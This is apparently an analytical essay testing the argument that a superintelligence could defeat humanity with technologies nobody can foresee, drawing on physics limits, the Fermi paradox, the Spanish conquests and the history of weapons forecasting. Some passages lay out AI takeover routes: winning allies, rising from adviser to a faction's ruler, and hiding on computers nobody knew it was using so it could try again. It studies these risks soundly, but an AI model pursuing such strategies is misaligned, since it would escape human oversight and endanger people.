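If Popper was right, a superintelligence also could not know in detail what it would discover until it had discovered it, so it could not safely start a conflict by counting on a weapon it had yet to invent. But his conclusion concerns only a predictor's own discoveries, so a more advanced mind might still be able to predict ours, as a teacher can often tell what a student will work out next.

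Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler example in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the person describes a round object turning on an axle. Giving that description amounts to inventing the wheel, so its invention is no longer a future event to predict. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this as one of four sources of unpredictability in MacIntyre's account. The others are people's inability to foresee all their own choices, the way people in a contest respond to one another, and small accidents with large effects. MacIntyre accepted that people can still make modest predictions, and thought a good life depends on being able to.

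The wheel example does not rule out less specific predictions. The Stone Age prophet could have predicted an effect, such as an easier way to move heavy loads, without describing the device. They could also have predicted a class of device, such as something that goes under the load and reduces its rubbing against the ground. Someone today can likewise predict that researchers will find better batteries without knowing what the batteries will be made of. "A superintelligence would find a decisive weapon" also predicts an effect, so Popper and MacIntyre have not shown that it is meaningless or impossible to support.

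According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought science mostly produces conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". The claim that a superintelligence would win with unforeseeable technologies has this form. But scientists usually derive such predictions from laws, and nobody has found a law for how much intelligence it takes to produce a decisive technology. The history of invention shows only a trend towards more powerful tools. Popper warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. The trend in weapons is still evidence for the claim, but it cannot by itself justify near-certainty.

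### Limits that apply to designs nobody has seen

Scientists can also foresee limits. The air conditioner is a good example. Any machine that uses work to pump heat from a room at temperature T(room) to warmer air at temperature T(outside) obeys the rule

heat removed ÷ work done ≤ T(room) / (T(outside) − T(room))

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a room at 20°C and air at 35°C, this gives 293 / 15, or about 19.5. Ordinary air conditioners manage three or four. An engineer can therefore say that no future design of this kind, however clever its inventor, will do more than about six times better at those temperatures.

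The limit of 19.5 does not apply to a roof panel that radiates heat into outer space, because the heat is going somewhere colder than the room. Such a panel can cool a building using very little work. A limit on one method may therefore be a poor guide to whether a goal can be reached, since another method may reach it too.

Yudkowsky accepts that some limits would apply to any mind. For example, he says no agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms and typically involve a few electronvolts of energy. Turning one element into another means changing the nucleus, which usually takes millions of electronvolts. Physicists can, however, make tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators.

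Conservation of energy rules out any machine that gives out more energy than it takes in or already had stored, so a superintelligence could not run factories without a source of energy. The law does little to limit harm, however, because a virus, for example, can do a great deal of damage with very little energy.

### Carroll's case that everyday physics is complete

The broadest limit comes from the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know all the basic laws behind everyday life, including those behind chemistry, biology and technology. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which combines the standard theory of particles and forces with Einstein's theory of gravity for cases where gravity is not extremely strong.

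Carroll relies on an unusual feature of the Core Theory. As an effective field theory, it comes with a stated range of energies per particle within which it should hold. Experiments have tested it up to about 10^11 electronvolts. Chemistry involves a few electronvolts, and the processes of everyday life stay below 10^9 electronvolts even if we include the nuclear reactions in the Sun.

One way the theory could still fail in everyday life is if known particles behave slightly differently from what physicists think. In an effective field theory, such corrections are typically about (E/Λ)^2 in size, so they shrink as the energy of a process, E, falls below the tested energy, Λ. For a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts, that is (10/10^11)^2, or one part in 10^20. This estimate assumes that the unknown numbers in the equations are of ordinary size, as physicists find when they can calculate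 them.

The other possibility is an unknown particle or force. A particle that affects ordinary matter should also appear when ordinary particles collide, because the theory links the two processes. Experiments at a large collider near Geneva measured the number of types of light, neutrino-like particle as 2.984, give or take 0.008. This matches the three known neutrinos and rules out another that interacts at least as strongly. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10^21 that pass through a person's body in a lifetime, only about one interacts with it. Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these would have to be so rare that a litre of space held only a few.

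Experiments show that any new force reaching further than a tenth of a millimetre would be weaker than gravity. Over the width of an atom, a new force could be at most a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

According to Carroll, the last new particle or force that engineers put to use was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947. Inventors since then have found cleverer ways to use particles and forces that physicists already knew, and he expects this to continue. The particles left to find either need a collider costing billions of dollars and vanish almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to control.

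A superintelligence might work at energies far outside those of everyday life, where Carroll's argument does not apply. But it would probably have to build enormous machines first, which would take time and be hard to hide, so this possibility makes premise 3 harder to defend.

Critics have questioned the step from colliders to living things. The physicist Don Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, says almost no direct evidence shows that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) points out that people's belief that small things determine large ones comes from experience with objects like cloth and thread, and may not hold at the smallest scales. Carroll concedes that there are gaps. For instance, a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produced it and a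 melon made of the same particles did not. He sees little reason to expect this and asks anyone who does to say how the equations should change, which seems fair. A technology that depended on such a force is possible, but nobody has found any hint of the force.

Carroll's 2010 blog post *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* claims that people understand the laws, not everything the laws allow. He compares physicists to people who know the rules of chess without being grandmasters, and lists high-temperature superconductors, consciousness and a cure for cancer among the things nobody understands. A superintelligence could still find technologies that people have missed, as a better chess player finds moves that others miss, so Carroll's argument rules out very little in the first three grades of technology.

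### The silence of the sky

Another possible limit comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives the usual estimate that a civilisation capable of travel between stars could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, which is long enough for this to have happened a hundred times even at the slowest speed.

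Yudkowsky treats the fact that no aliens have reached us as weak evidence against the most powerful technologies being possible. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, aliens could have reached us from much further away, so their absence would be more surprising.

How strong this evidence is depends on whether there are any aliens. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone. Suppose also that if aliens exist, we would certainly have noticed them if faster-than-light travel were possible, and would have a 50 per cent chance of noticing them otherwise. Then

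P(silence, given faster-than-light travel) = 0.5

P(silence, given no such travel) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Someone who began with a 3 per cent belief in such travel should lower it to about 2 per cent. If the chance that we are alone were only 10 per cent, the same calculation would lower it to about 0.6 per cent.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, find a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, once uncertainty about the origin of life is properly taken into account. The absence of any sign of other civilisations is then weak evidence about technology. The same would be true if, as the 2009 paper suggests, civilisations cannot sustain rapid growth for long and so never spread far.

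Even a strong version of this evidence would concern the wrong technologies, because a weapon that let its owner dominate one planet would be invisible from other stars. We also can't conclude that the sky is silent because such weapons destroy everyone who invents them. Sandberg and his colleagues note that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, that would do little to explain the silence.

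### Earlier generations and the theories nobody thought of

People have been wrong about limits before, and Yudkowsky asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. A computer science blog raised the same objection to Carroll. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) suggests that leading thinkers at many times, from the ancient Greeks to the physicists after Newton, could have said they understood the physics of everyday life.

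Carroll has two replies. The first is that an effective field theory specifies where it could fail, while Newton's law of gravity did not. Newton's law might have broken down when gravity was strong, when it was weak, or when objects moved fast, and people could find out only by looking. The second is that physicists in 1900 could not explain everyday facts, such as why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. Carroll says no everyday phenomenon today conflicts with known laws, and he challenges his critics to name one. Our position therefore differs from that of earlier generations, though his first reply assumes that the basic principles of quantum theory and relativity hold.

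The philosopher Kyle Stanford has developed a more careful version of the historical objection. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but this works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces this worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could ever dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable. Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, argues from history that nobody could. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as the ones they accepted.

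Stanford thinks the cause lies partly in the human mind. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes his view that our faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities. If so, a different and better mind might find some that we miss, as premise 1 suggests.

The history is also relevant to a sceptic who finds a flaw in each of ten proposed weapons and concludes that no decisive weapon exists. That reasoning fails if the list is incomplete. The same problem applies to people who examine ten defences against a superintelligence and conclude that no defence would work, since there may be defences that nobody has thought of.

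Discovering an unconceived theory also need not make unconceived technologies possible. When Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, cannonballs kept landing in the same places. A successor to the Core Theory would likewise have to match its predictions wherever experiments have tested them, including in ordinary chemistry, so it need not make any new device possible under those conditions. It would matter for technology mainly in untested conditions, which, according to Carroll's argument, are far from anything easy to build.

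*Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes Stanford's argument as an induction from every field and period of science, but Stanford's own case studies are 19th-century theories of heredity, from a time when biologists knew little about what happens inside cells. They are better evidence that we are missing possibilities in biology or psychology than that we are missing laws of physics.

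Mizrahi (2016), in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, shows how arguing from past failures of imagination can go too far. If those failures are a reason to distrust scientific theories, similar failures in the history of philosophy are a reason to distrust philosophical theories, including Stanford's. The solution is to assess how good the evidence is in each field.

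### The grades that survive

By that standard, a technology based on unknown laws is the weakest candidate. It remains possible, but only if neither the experimental limits nor Carroll's reasoning rules it out, and a superintelligence would then have to build it without a giant collider. Anyone who assigns more than a small probability to humanity losing this way needs a good reason.

Physics poses little obstacle to better versions of known technologies or new combinations of known effects, since both use only effects known to be possible. Physical limits still apply, but they usually lie well beyond what engineers have achieved, as with the air conditioner. Whether any of these technologies would be decisive depends on defences as well as physics.

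New uses of poorly understood systems also remain possible, and they are the only kind of technology here that could be strongly uncontainable even though the underlying laws are known. Chemists know the laws that govern the molecules in a cell, yet they often cannot tell what a new drug will do without trying it. Some of the machinery that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, such as artificial ribosomes, belongs in this category, as would an unexpected way of influencing people's minds. Yudkowsky regards human psychology as a likely field for strong uncontainability because it is complicated and earlier discoveries about how to exploit it were often surprising.

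Technologies that people would not recognise even from a description are also hard to invent, for the same reason. If nobody can tell from a description whether a drug will work, a superintelligence may have to test it too. It could manage with fewer tests if it understood cells or minds much better than we do, or could simulate them accurately. Otherwise, the harder a system's behaviour is to calculate, the more experiments a superintelligence has to run, and the more time people have to notice them.

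## The comparison with gunpowder and the Spanish conquests

Armies have sometimes faced weapons that nobody on their side had known were possible. Defenders of the argument cite these cases because they look like past examples of premise 2. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea when they imagine a cavalry regiment from 1825 "facing down the firepower of a modern military", an image Kraus quotes.

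Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar comparison between states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They write that the only country with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", because it could speed up all its later military research. They think its new weapons might include a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, sensors that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, and "unknown unknowns" that nobody can foresee today.

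Written out, the inference is:

1. In the past, a side with much better technology defeated a far larger opponent by means the opponent could not have foreseen.
2. A superintelligence would have at least as large a technological lead over humanity.
3. So a superintelligence would defeat humanity by means that people cannot foresee.

The first step makes two claims, one about why one side won and one about what the other side could have known, and either could be true without the other. Cavalry officers in 1825 knew muskets and cannon well, and could have imagined a machine gun as a musket that fires hundreds of times a minute. A few modern machine guns would still destroy their regiment. The regiment would lose again the next day, even after learning exactly what had hit it. The example shows that a large enough gap in technology is decisive, even if the losers had imagined the weapon that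 defeats them.

The conquest of Mexico is a better test, since its people had never seen gunpowder, steel or horses.

### A thousand Spaniards and their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Other counts are slightly lower. The Mexica, who dominated the Aztec empire, ruled several million subjects from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people.

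Cortés entered the city that November and later took the emperor, Moctezuma, prisoner. In mid-1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out. The historian Camilla Townsend (2003) writes in *Burying the White Gods* that between 400 and 600 of Cortés's men and at least a thousand of their native allies died as they fled along the causeways. Cortés returned the next spring with 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or guns, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 cannon. The city fell in August 1521, more than two years after he had landed.

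By the final assault, most of Cortés's army was native. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) gives him about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. On those figures, Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of their own side, and the two armies may have been about the same size. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been an enemy of the Mexica. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, summarises his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

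Guns contributed little to the Spanish conquests, for reasons Restall gives in an extract in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). The harquebus, a handheld gun, was so unwieldy that its barrel needed a tripod, and its powder was often too damp to fire in the tropics. The few soldiers who had one were lucky to get off a single shot before using it as a club or dropping it for a sword. Reloading took two minutes, according to Kokotajlo's 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Cannon were scarce and hard to move in a country without suitable roads.

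Historians disagree about how much the rest of the equipment mattered. Restall gives most of the credit to the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than the Mexica's obsidian weapons. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, another review of his book, agrees about the sword but finds him less convincing when he disputes the general superiority of Spanish weapons. Townsend stresses horses and armour. She writes that three horsemen could rescue a losing fight, and that after his expulsion from the city Cortés campaigned for several weeks before losing a single Spaniard.

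But darts from a spear-thrower could pierce even plate armour at close range, and stone arrowheads that shattered against a breastplate could spray splinters into the wearer's eyes, according to HistoryNet. Kokotajlo says many Spaniards swapped metal armour for the local cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan and badly weakened its army, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* treats it as no less important than Spanish arms and strategy. Townsend doubts that it decided the war, since it struck Cortés's native allies too. Restall thinks disease, native disunity and steel explain most of the outcome, and that without any one of them the expedition would very probably have failed. If he is right, the Spanish needed better technology to win, but it was far from enough on its own.

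Townsend argues that technology played a larger role, but she counts ships, navigation and printing presses as well as weapons. Seven ships carrying men and supplies reached the coast in mid-1520, and three more came in early 1521. During the siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, and many of Cortés's allies left him. By Cortés's own account, the allies came back just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows.

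She also argues that technology helped to win the allies. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before the Tlaxcalans made peace, and they had no way to protect their families from his horsemen. This is a good reply to the claim that the alliances make the weapons irrelevant. But the most important technology in her account was a supply line to a continent full of shipyards and armourers, which is very different from a single unforeseeable weapon.

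### How long the weapons stayed mysterious

Before the first Spanish ship appeared off their coast in 1517, the Mexica could not have described a gun or a horse. A Mexica adviser would have been wrong to argue that no foreign power could have decisive weapons just because nobody could name any. The conquest therefore gives some support to premise 4.

The mystery faded quickly, though. Moctezuma had the coast watched after 1517, and when Cortés landed, court painters recorded how many men, boats and horses (which they called "deer") he had brought. Some villagers at first took a horse and its rider for a single creature, according to a friar who arrived a few years later, but they realized their mistake within days. Townsend finds little evidence for the story that the Mexica believed the Spaniards were gods. The story seems to have emerged decades after the war, partly because the children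 of the defeated nobility wanted to explain why their parents had failed.

The Mexica adapted in battle within weeks or months. The Florentine Codex, a history that native scholars compiled with a Spanish friar, describes warriors who began to zigzag once they saw what the guns could do (Wired Humanities, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 22*, translated by James Lockhart). Canoe crews on the lake zigzagged too. The Mexica also made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, and once lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them.

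The Mexica also captured a cannon that the Spaniards had abandoned. They dragged it away and threw it into the water, according to a Mexica account in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Besiege Tenochtitlan with Brigantines*. Townsend considers this wise. The Mexica had no ammunition for the cannon and nobody trained to fire it, so the best they could do was stop the Spaniards from getting it back. They understood what the weapon did but lacked an industry that could supply and replace it.

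Kokotajlo tried to find out how much the initial surprise hurt the Mexica by writing down predictions, reading a long 19th-century history of the conquests and then scoring them. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he concludes that the Mexica learned fairly fast but only by losing battles, and that they never mastered the pike, which he thinks was their best weapon against cavalry. He also guesses that if they had secretly watched Spain and its Caribbean colonies for twenty years beforehand, they would have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him.

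Townsend's account suggests that knowledge would have helped less than Kokotajlo thinks. She thinks Moctezuma already knew that he could not beat the Spaniards quickly in open country, and that he feared heavy losses near the capital would set off revolts among his subjects. Nobody can rerun the war to settle the disagreement, but if Kokotajlo is right, being unable to foresee an opponent's methods can be a severe disadvantage even when those methods are easy to understand afterwards.

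The Mexica had two years to learn. A weapon that killed nearly everyone in a day would leave its victims no time to do so, but the Spanish conquest is not a precedent for such a weapon.

Surprise mattered more in Peru. Francisco Pizarro arrived there in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war, and persuaded the Inca emperor Atahualpa to meet him. The emperor's retinue came unarmed, and the Spaniards killed them and took Atahualpa hostage. His army held back, probably for fear of endangering his life. In Kokotajlo's reading, the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro had questioned Cortés about it in person.

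Pizarro's men used guns in the ambush, but the essential move was kidnapping the Inca ruler, which required no new technology. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk called the kidnapping a weak form of the uncontainability that Yudkowsky describes, arguing that the Incas had not considered that a guest might seize their ruler. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well and that European kings had also walked into ambushes. The kidnapping did not end the war. A later Inca ruler rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

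### Kokotajlo's opposite conclusion

Kokotajlo thinks the conquests show that a takeover does not require a wonder weapon. The Spaniards were a little better equipped than their opponents and, he believes, had more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples, and these advantages were enough.

His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in the years up to 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. Like Cortés, he relied on local allies.

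Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of getting people to obey. A small force wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next. He argues that an AI could do the same without inventing swarms of tiny self-copying robots if it had better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and spreading propaganda. It might begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as that faction's real ruler.

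*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the conquistadors won by ordinary attacks and sieges, and argues that an AI could win with drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots only somewhat better than today's. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, contrasts the usual argument, which relies on superintelligence and advanced technology, with a case in which the AIs have only human-like research and planning abilities.

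This reading makes human defeat more likely but unspecified technology less important. In the earlier formula for an AI's chance of winning, K was the chance that it wins by methods people can already name, and U was the chance that it wins with unspecified technology if those methods fail. Suppose someone puts K at 20 per cent and U at 50 per cent. The total is 60 per cent, of which unspecified technology contributes 40 points. If Kokotajlo persuades them to raise K to 60 per cent, the total rises to 80 per cent, but unspecified technology contributes only 20 points.

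The conquest supports premise 2 if Spanish equipment was overwhelming and incomprehensible, but supports Kokotajlo if it was only a modest improvement on what the Mexica had, so it cannot fully support both. The slow guns, the cloth armour and the speed with which the Mexica adapted all suggest that the improvement was modest.

Kokotajlo's argument is open to challenge because it is hard to separate the effect of modest advantages from that of the epidemic. When readers pressed him on this, he added a caveat that such conquests may happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. He now gives Cortés a better than 10 per cent chance of winning without disease, and possibly better than even. The low end of that range is consistent with Restall's view that Cortés would very likely have failed.

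### An opponent from inside the same society

The gap between Spain and Mexico developed over thousands of years. Townsend, following the scientist Jared Diamond, traces it to farming. The Fertile Crescent had wild wheat and peas, which were rich in protein and worth farming full time. People in Mexico had to spend millennia turning a wild grass with tiny seeds into maize. Eurasians therefore settled earlier and had longer to build up large populations, metalworking and ships. Neither side knew the other existed, so the Mexica could not copy Eurasian advances or interfere with them. The modern army in Yudkowsky and Soares's image also depends on mines, factories and training developed over two centuries.

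Spain's workshops were on another continent, where the Mexica could not reach them. An AI would begin inside the society it opposed, in data centres that people could reach, and with the same laboratories, computer chips and weapons that people have. To build anything better, it would need to use factories that people own or get people to help, and they might notice.

Starting on the inside would also give an AI some advantages that Cortés lacked. He landed knowing almost nothing about Mexico and depended on translators, whereas an AI that had learned from human writing would already know our languages, institutions and quarrels. But the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan relied on the city for food, and when its people stopped feeding them, their horses ate the straw mats off the floors. An AI would likewise depend on people for electricity and repairs, at least at first.

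The version from Hendrycks and colleagues largely avoids this problem. A country with superintelligence would have its own territory, army and industry, so it would resemble Spain much more closely than a lone AI would.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a machine thinking 10,000 times as fast as people would make centuries of progress in much less time. This reply is strong to the extent that the technological gap consists of ideas. An AI would also start with today's industry, so it would not have to build steel mills and chip factories from scratch.

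But ideas were only part of the Spanish lead, as the sunken cannon shows. A superintelligence would still have to make whatever today's factories cannot. How long that took would depend on the technology and on how much the superintelligence could speed up the experiments.

### The expeditions that failed

People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, but Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases unfairly. He says that three men from the same region of Europe made vast conquests within about thirty years, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

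Restall's account is less favourable, since he says failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. One of his examples is Francisco de Montejo, who set out to conquer the Maya of Yucatán in 1527. Montejo had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, but by the mid-1530s his men had abandoned the peninsula. A reader of Kokotajlo's predictions suggested that the Maya held out better because they were already divided among many small states, with no single emperor for an invader to capture.

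If most expeditions failed, better weapons gave each one less than an even chance of success, far below the near-certainty that the strong form of the argument requires. But Spain could keep trying. If each expedition had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed would be 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 per cent. Montejo's son did conquer much of Yucatán in the 1540s, although the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697. When Townsend calls the defeat of the Mexica inevitable, she means that Cortés or some later expedition would have succeeded.

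An AI that failed might not get another attempt. After the Mexica drove Cortés out in 1520, he recovered in Tlaxcala, beyond their reach, and returned within a year. To try again, an AI would need a similar refuge, such as computers that nobody knew it was using.

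## How well people have foreseen decisive technologies

The Mexica could not have described a gun before the Spaniards came, but one conquest can't show how often decisive weapons take people by surprise. If somebody has usually named such weapons well in advance, the fact that nobody can name one today matters more than premise 4 allows, but it matters little if they have usually come as a surprise.

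How well people foresaw a technology also depends on which people we mean. A novelist may imagine a weapon that leading scientists dismiss, and both may know about it years before its victims do. The atomic bomb is the best-documented example.

### From a novel to a bomb

In 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford wrote that the atoms of radioactive elements hold an enormous store of energy. H. G. Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on this idea. In the novel, scientists learn to release this energy in 1933, and atomic bombs later destroy the world's great cities. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) also describes a 1915 American novel about an atomic bomb, co-written by a physicist, and Karel Čapek's *Krakatit* (1924).

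These writers drew on the study of radioactivity, which physicists began in earnest only in 1896, although a French photography researcher had noticed by 1861 that uranium salts gave off invisible radiation. In 1890 hardly anyone had reason to suspect that atoms stored useful energy, so the absence of atomic bombs from the fiction of that time was not evidence that such bombs were impossible.

Wells also had no idea how the bomb would work. In the novel, the key discovery comes from "a wonderful combination of induction, intuition, and luck". He predicted an effect without describing a device, as MacIntyre's Stone Age prophet could have done with the wheel. Anyone who concluded that atomic bombs were impossible because Wells could not explain the mechanism would have been wrong.

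Rutherford was much less hopeful. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, defends the remark on the grounds that he was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms and used far more energy than it released. But the editors of Szilard's memoirs quote a much broader version in a note, in which he doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. He seems to have been right about that one method but wrong to doubt that atomic energy would become commercially useful.

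Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent, which is close to the argument Popper later made. As Szilard crossed a street, he thought of using neutrons, particles discovered the year before. If an atom absorbed one neutron, split and released two, those could split two more atoms, and so on. Eighty doublings would turn one neutron into about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

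Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), he recalls that he could not interest other physicists in the idea, and that Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. He applied for a patent in 1934. Because he had read H. G. Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean, he later assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret, and it stayed secret until 1949.

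Also in 1934, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that uranium hit by neutrons might break into large pieces. It took four more years of experiments to show that she was right. Szilard nearly gave up in the meantime, withdrawing his patent on 21 December 1938, according to the notes to his *Reminiscences*. Within days, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei were splitting, and Szilard reinstated the patent the next month.

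Even then, many physicists thought a bomb was impossible. Over 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission, but a reaction using slow neutrons would burst its container before releasing much more energy than ordinary explosives.

*The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) filled the gap in this reasoning by proposing to separate out the rare uranium-235, in which fast neutrons would multiply tens of thousands of times more quickly than slow ones. Apparently nobody had seriously considered this, although all the necessary data had been published in journals. The bomb was now close to being a new combination of known effects, and two people could tell from a few pages of arithmetic that it would probably work.

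Frisch and Peierls were much less accurate about how hard the bomb would be to build. They estimated that it needed about 600 grams of uranium-235, but the modern figure is about 46 kilograms (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). They imagined a plant with 100,000 separating tubes that would produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, 600 grams would have taken six days, but 46 kilograms would have taken 460. When the United States built the bomb, about 90 per cent of the money went on factories and producing the nuclear material. This matters for premise 3 because the idea took few resources compared with carrying it out.

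### Experts who had been told, and victims who had not

Frisch and Peierls did not know whether Germany had also thought of building an atomic bomb. They wanted their memorandum kept secret in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea. They suggested that Britain could find out by watching the uranium mines under German control, German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of the chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. Nobody could have drawn up that list without knowing what the weapon was, so people who can't foresee a weapon are also less able to notice someone building it.

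During the Second World War, Japan had small atomic research projects, but its physicists doubted that any country could finish a bomb before the war ended. The people of Hiroshima had no warning of what kind of weapon would be used against them.

Some Americans who knew about the project did not believe in it either. Admiral William Leahy, who presided over the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites this as evidence that sudden technological jumps can shock even top experts. But Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives, and the physicists building the bomb had good reasons to expect it to work. His mistake better illustrates strong uncontainability, because he had been told about the weapon but would have had to learn more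 physics before expecting it to succeed.

Even the relevant experts can foresee a weapon and still misjudge how powerful it will be. In 1954 the designers of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that they had assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

A novelist described the atomic bomb's effects 31 years before 1945, Szilard had the idea of the chain reaction 12 years before, and Frisch and Peierls had a practical way to make a bomb 5 years before. The absence of such a weapon from fiction would therefore have been better evidence that no bomb was coming than the absence of a workable design, since engineers had nothing specific to propose until quite late. Today's writers have imagined plenty of decisive weapons, including molecular machines.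 If the bomb is a guide, nobody being able to explain how to build these weapons is some evidence about what human research will produce in the next few years, but little evidence about the next thirty.

### A missile that people could see coming and a material they could not

The intercontinental missile was easier to predict. Before the Soviet Union first tested one successfully in 1957, a bomber needed about 14 hours to fly from Moscow to New York. The missile cut this to about 24 minutes. Grace (2020) explains why this jump was predictable in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a report for AI Impacts. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rockets were also improving faster than aircraft. Anyone following both trends could have worked out that rockets with enough range would be far faster than any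 bomber.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, surprised even the experts. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. In 1957 physicists developed a successful theory of superconductivity, and they thought it ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that limit, and the next year a related material worked above 90 kelvin. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

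The discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986 shows the risk of relying on expert opinion about what is impossible, although superconductors are not weapons. Before then, an outsider who asked the leading specialists would have become more confident of the wrong answer. Physicists had a good theory of how some superconductors work, and they assumed its temperature limit applied to all of them. The new materials exceeded that limit without breaking any basic law of physics.

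### Scoring the forecasters

Famous examples can support either side, since people remember both Wells's success and Leahy's failure. Several researchers have instead scored whole collections of forecasts.

The most relevant study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army's research laboratory. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sets of writings from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated each prediction on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction counted as true only if the technology was on sale, in at least experimental use, or proven in a tested prototype somewhere in the world.

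The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons fired at targets in plain view averaged only 0.50, partly because forecasters contradicted one another. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another said no such gun would be available.

This is a good record, but it provides little evidence about how well people foresee decisive surprises. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the weapons most likely to be decisive. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "X may be possible if research goes well" into "X will be available". The scientists who scored the forecasts worked for the Army, which had an interest in showing that long-range research planning works. Many of the forecasts were so vague that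 the scorers had to decide what the forecaster had meant.

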